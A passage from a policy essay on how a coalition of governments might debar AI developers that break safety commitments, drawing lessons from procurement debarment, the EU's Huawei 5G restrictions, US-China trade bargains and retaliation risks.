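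In AI, the governments that would have to cooperate have no common owner, and their regulators do not yet share definitions of a breach. The biggest difference is that nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, with France's Mistral the best-known exception. Excluding a developer would therefore mean that its host country penalises its own company, while most other countries give up a product they cannot make themselves.

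### Who would gain and who would lose

In 2013 Yukins considered whether US agencies should automatically adopt the World Bank's debarments, and how each affected group would react. He expected campaign groups to be the keenest, because they lack the staff to monitor contracts or check whether a firm has reformed. Officials who handle debarments would be less keen, because they use the threat of debarment to get firms to cooperate with investigators and pay compensation, and an automatic penalty would remove that leverage. Purchasing agencies would want to keep the right to use an essential or repentant supplier. Contractors would resist most fiercely, since debarments could spread "like falling dominos across the globe".

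Similar divisions would probably appear in AI. Groups such as the Future of Life Institute might welcome automatic exclusion, while AI safety institutes might fear losing access to developers' models. Ministries already using Larch, the invented developer, would ask for exemptions.

A firm's competitors would matter in a market with so few companies, although Yukins does not treat them as a separate group. OpenAI, Google and xAI all stood to gain when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. A country with its own developer may also have commercial reasons to exclude a foreign one, so France might be more willing to debar an American company than to debar Mistral.

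Yukins thought the groups could more easily agree on a milder arrangement, in which governments would publish their debarments in databases and officials would have to check them before awarding a contract. The firm could explain what it had fixed, and the official would decide whether to award it the contract. This would remove most of the political obstacles, but debarment might lose most of its effect, because an official who depended on Larch's model could read about the debarment and sign the contract anyway.

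### Huawei and Europe's 5G networks

The EU has already tried leaving such a decision to each member. In January 2020 it adopted a "toolbox" for the security of 5G mobile networks, according to 5G Observatory's *5G cybersecurity toolbox implementation*. It included a request, not legally binding, that governments reduce their exposure to high-risk suppliers, which in practice meant Huawei and its smaller Chinese competitor ZTE.

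Three years later, ten of the 27 members had restricted such suppliers, according to a Commission statement published by EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The number rose to 11 by February 2024 and 13 by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on* (2026). By a stricter count in Cullen International's *National frameworks for high risk suppliers in Europe* (2026), only nine members were restricting Huawei's and ZTE's equipment in practice. Most of the others had given themselves the power to do so but had not used it.

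Cost was one reason Germany and Spain resisted the EU's plans to ban Huawei equipment. In late 2024, about 60% of Germany's 5G radio sites still used it. Under a timetable Germany agreed with operators, they must remove critical components from the core of their networks by the end of 2026 and from the wider radio network by the end of 2029. Spain's Telefónica renewed a Huawei contract in late 2024 that runs until 2030. Both governments argue that a ban would make it more expensive to upgrade networks for AI data centres, because the European alternatives, Ericsson and Nokia, are already working at capacity (The Next Web's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels’ plans to ban Huawei gear* (2026)). The chief executives of 17 European operators warned that removing the equipment could use up money they need for 5G and 6G, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G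 Buildout* (2026) in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily.

Strand Consult (2026), a telecoms consultancy, disputes the operators' view of the cost. It estimates that the EU's exposure to high-risk suppliers was about 30% at the start of 2026, down from about 45% a few years earlier, and expects it to fall further before a binding law takes effect. If that is right, a deadline set now would force operators to replace less equipment than the 2024 totals suggest.

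Governments also feared retaliation. In December 2019 the Chinese ambassador to Germany reportedly warned that German carmakers could lose access to China's market if Germany excluded Huawei, according to IEEE ComSoc's *StrandConsult Analysis*. Sweden banned Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks in October 2020. It had a strong domestic supplier, Ericsson, to replace Huawei, but Ericsson was also an obvious target for China, and its revenue there fell 46% the following year.

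### The attempt to make exclusion binding

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed turning the recommendation into law. "It didn't work on a voluntary basis," said Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible (De La Feld, 2026). Under the proposal, the Commission could designate a foreign country as a cybersecurity concern and classify suppliers that country controls as high-risk. Mobile operators would have 36 months to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks, and a government that failed to enforce the rule could face penalties.

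EU member states objected that national security is their own responsibility. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice supported that principle in a case involving the Estonian operator Elisa, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). In June several telecoms ministers called the exclusion mechanism the most controversial part of the bill (Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*). Governments also asked for a more flexible deadline for removing risky suppliers, based on the level of risk and the available alternatives (Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*).

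By the end of November, EU governments had reportedly dropped the power to designate countries because they feared Chinese retaliation. They kept the power to restrict individual companies, so Huawei could still face a ban (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). The Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis criticised the retreat, arguing that the EU would lose influence if it would not name its adversaries (Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, 2026).

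This history is mostly discouraging for a shared AI scheme. The EU has common courts, a common market and a commission that can sue member states, yet fewer than half of those states acted in six years. An AI coalition would have weaker institutions and might have to act against an ally's company. But replacing a model should be quicker than replacing antennas on thousands of masts. Governments banned DeepSeek from official devices within weeks, when hardly any of their agencies depended on it. Committing to a scheme would be easier before governments build tax collection or hospital systems around a few developers' models.

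The late change to the EU bill is also somewhat encouraging. Governments were willing to restrict a company even though they would not condemn a country, and a list of developers that broke specific promises would not require them to condemn any country.

### When exclusion becomes a bargaining chip

A government can also weaken a coalition by trading an exclusion for something else. In autumn 2025 the United States suspended its 50 percent rule about a month after introducing it. The rule had extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. In exchange for the suspension, China agreed to suspend new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The Treasury Secretary announced the suspension in a television interview, although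 the Commerce Department had written the rule (ArentFox Schiff, 2025). The suspension applied worldwide (Thompson Hine, 2025), so subsidiaries of listed companies in other countries also benefited from the bargain with China.

The two governments renewed their concessions in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the American suspension to 10 January 2027 without giving a reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce. China extended two suspensions for the same two months. One covers 11 American companies on its "unreliable entity list", which bars them from trading with China or making new investments there (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026)). The other covers 16 American entities to which China had banned exports of goods with military uses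 (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)).

None of the companies had to change its behaviour to get this relief. If a coalition handled AI exclusions the same way, a developer might do better to lobby its government for a trade deal than to run the missing tests. The other members would have paid to replace Larch's model, only to see the government that debarred Larch lift the debarment in exchange for lower tariffs.

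The scheme could make such trades less useful. If a government overruled its regulator and lifted a debarment early, the other members could keep enforcing it until an independent reviewer confirmed that the developer had met the original conditions. Larch would then regain one customer from the trade deal instead of eight. The development banks must all follow the first bank's decision on release, but they don't negotiate tariffs, so they don't face this kind of pressure.

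### Retaliation by the developer's home country

China's response to the EU bill gives some idea of what a coalition could expect. In April 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry told the Commission that the proposal could break World Trade Organization rules and take over security powers that belong to EU members. Several EU governments were also making the second argument. The ministry threatened "corresponding countermeasures" if the EU passed the law and discriminated against Chinese companies.

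A home country can also forbid companies to obey a foreign exclusion. Under rules issued in 2021, China's commerce ministry can order Chinese companies and citizens not to comply with a foreign law that the ministry considers unjustified. A separate law from the same year lets Chinese companies sue organisations that carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. If a coalition required its contractors to stop using DeepSeek, a German carmaker with factories in China might have to either give up a public contract at home or risk a lawsuit in a Chinese court.

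The EU has had a blocking statute since 1996 that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. It had little effect after the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, because most large European companies valued the American market more than the Iranian one and left Iran anyway. Blocking laws therefore work best for countries whose markets companies cannot do without, such as China and the United States.

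American retaliation might worry allies more. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming Mistral as a possible target, if the EU continued what the office called discriminatory treatment of American ones. A coalition that debarred an American developer without Washington's support could face the same threat, even if it had good evidence of a breach.

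Members could reduce the danger by agreeing to respond together. Since late 2023, the EU has had a legal instrument that lets it answer economic pressure on any member with joint trade restrictions. A wider coalition could promise a similar response, or promise to compensate the member that suffered most. Either promise would be hard to keep if retaliation fell on one country's carmakers and the other members had none.

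### Customers who go elsewhere

An exclusion may also drive customers to suppliers that the coalition cannot control. In a letter dated 3 August 2026 and quoted by Spencer Fane, five Democratic senators criticised the US administration's restrictions on AI models. They warned that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave customers more reason to adopt downloadable models from Chinese companies, and asked how it would avoid pushing allies towards Chinese alternatives.

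The senators complained about unpredictability as much as restriction. In June, Anthropic's customers lost two models within hours, under a letter with no published criteria. A scheme with written offences, a warning and several months to change supplier would give customers less reason to distrust every American developer. But the scheme would not help if the replacement were cheaper and came from a company that had made no safety promises.

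In public procurement, the coalition could deal with this by requiring every supplier, including companies that build products on downloadable Chinese models, to meet the same few conditions. A ministry that dropped Larch would then have to choose another tested model. Private companies and governments outside the coalition could still switch to untested models, and if enough did, the exclusion could leave the public less safe even though it punished a real breach.

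### What could hold a coalition together

Even governments that support a scheme may be tempted to let others enforce it. Suppose Larch has broken its promise, and each government that enforces the debarment must spend $10 million on a replacement. If at least five of the ten governments that buy from Larch enforce it, developers will take the next threat seriously, which is worth $15 million to each of the ten. With six or seven members, any one of them can leave, save $10 million and still receive the benefit. With only five, a government that leaves saves $10 million but loses $15 million, so it has a reason to stay. The coalition therefore tends to shrink to the smallest size that works, and an emergency in one member's tax office could then break it.

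The rules on opting out can counter this. Under the 5G toolbox, a government that did nothing kept Huawei in its networks, whereas under the banks' agreement, a member has to enforce a debarment unless it notifies the others that it will not. Governments would find it more embarrassing to announce an exemption for Larch and publish their reasons than to ignore a recommendation. That embarrassment may help explain why no bank had used its opt-out by early 2016.

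Financial support could also help governments stick to the list. In Croatia, Denmark, Finland, France and the Netherlands, national frameworks explicitly let operators that must remove high-risk equipment ask the state for compensation, according to Cullen International. In June 2026 the United States urged NATO allies to spend part of their growing defence budgets on replacing Huawei components, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *US urges NATO allies to use defence funds to replace Huawei gear* (2026). AI coalition members could pay into a fund that covered part of a poorer member's switching costs. In the example above, paying each enforcing government more than $10 million would remove the temptation to leave, but the members would have to find the money.

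Other buyers may strengthen the coalition by copying its list without joining. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank copies the development banks' list. According to Yukins, 2008 guidance from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government foreign-aid agency, barred firms from contracts the agency funded if the World Bank had declared them ineligible. Both could trust a list that other institutions had based on investigations of individual firms. They would have had less reason to copy one that changed with the state of trade talks.

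A large coalition may also be unnecessary. Five governments have authority over most of the advanced chip supply: the United States, where Nvidia and most chip designers are; Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips; South Korea, which leads in the memory the chips need; and the Netherlands and Japan, which supply essential machines. American companies also run the largest cloud services. Five members can monitor one another more easily than thirty, and by restricting chips and cloud services they can hurt even a developer that sells nothing to governments. But each member would be almost indispensable, so one refusal could do more damage than several opt-outs from a large procurement scheme. Agreement could also be slow, since four of these governments took about six years to restrict the Chinese chipmaker SMIC.

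### Which governments would have to take part

The necessary members depend on where the developer is based and what the coalition wants to take away.

| Measure | American developer | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public contracts | The United States, the largest single public buyer | China, which controls most of the developer's likely public sales |
| Chips | The United States; others are unlikely to act against its wishes | The United States and its chipmaking partners, which already restrict supplies |
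| Rented computing | The United States, which has authority over Amazon, Google and Microsoft | The United States and countries that host data centres, such as Malaysia and Singapore |
| Market access | The United States for home sales; the EU, Britain, Japan and other large markets for the rest | China for home sales; other large markets for exports, though downloaded copies would remain |

Nobody can cut off an American developer's access to computing power without the US government's cooperation. Taiwan could in theory forbid TSMC to make chips for Google, but it relies on American weapons for its defence and is unlikely to risk losing them. The US government has the necessary powers, as it showed when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it would be much less likely to promise in advance to use them whenever an EU or Japanese regulator found a breach.

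Without the United States, other governments would have to rely on access to their own markets as leverage. The developer in the earlier example makes $10 billion in yearly profit, faces a 50% chance of a three-year exclusion and would recover a fifth of lost sales through evasion. At a discount factor of 0.9, three years of losses are worth 2.71 times one year's loss. If the EU, Britain, Japan and a few other countries provided a third of the developer's profit and closed their markets completely, its expected loss would be about $3.6 billion, enough to outweigh a $2 billion gain from skipping a test. If they only debarred it from public contracts, and those made up a tenth of its profit there, the expected loss would be about $0.36 billion. A coalition without the United States could therefore deter an American developer, but probably only by closing its markets completely, the measure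 that would cost its own companies most and give the United States the strongest reason to retaliate.

Chinese developers present a different problem, because the United States already denies them much of what a coalition would threaten to withhold. The American data-centre rule of November 2026 applies to Chinese companies whatever their safety record. The threat of losing chips cannot deter a developer that would be denied them even if it kept every commitment. If Beijing took part, it could bind its developers, since it controls their home market and can bar public bodies from using their models. If it stayed out, the coalition would have to offer Chinese developers something in return for accepting outside tests, such as licences for a limited number of chips or hours of rented computing, which it could withdraw after a breach. Washington would have to agree to give a competitor computing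 power that it has spent years trying to withhold.
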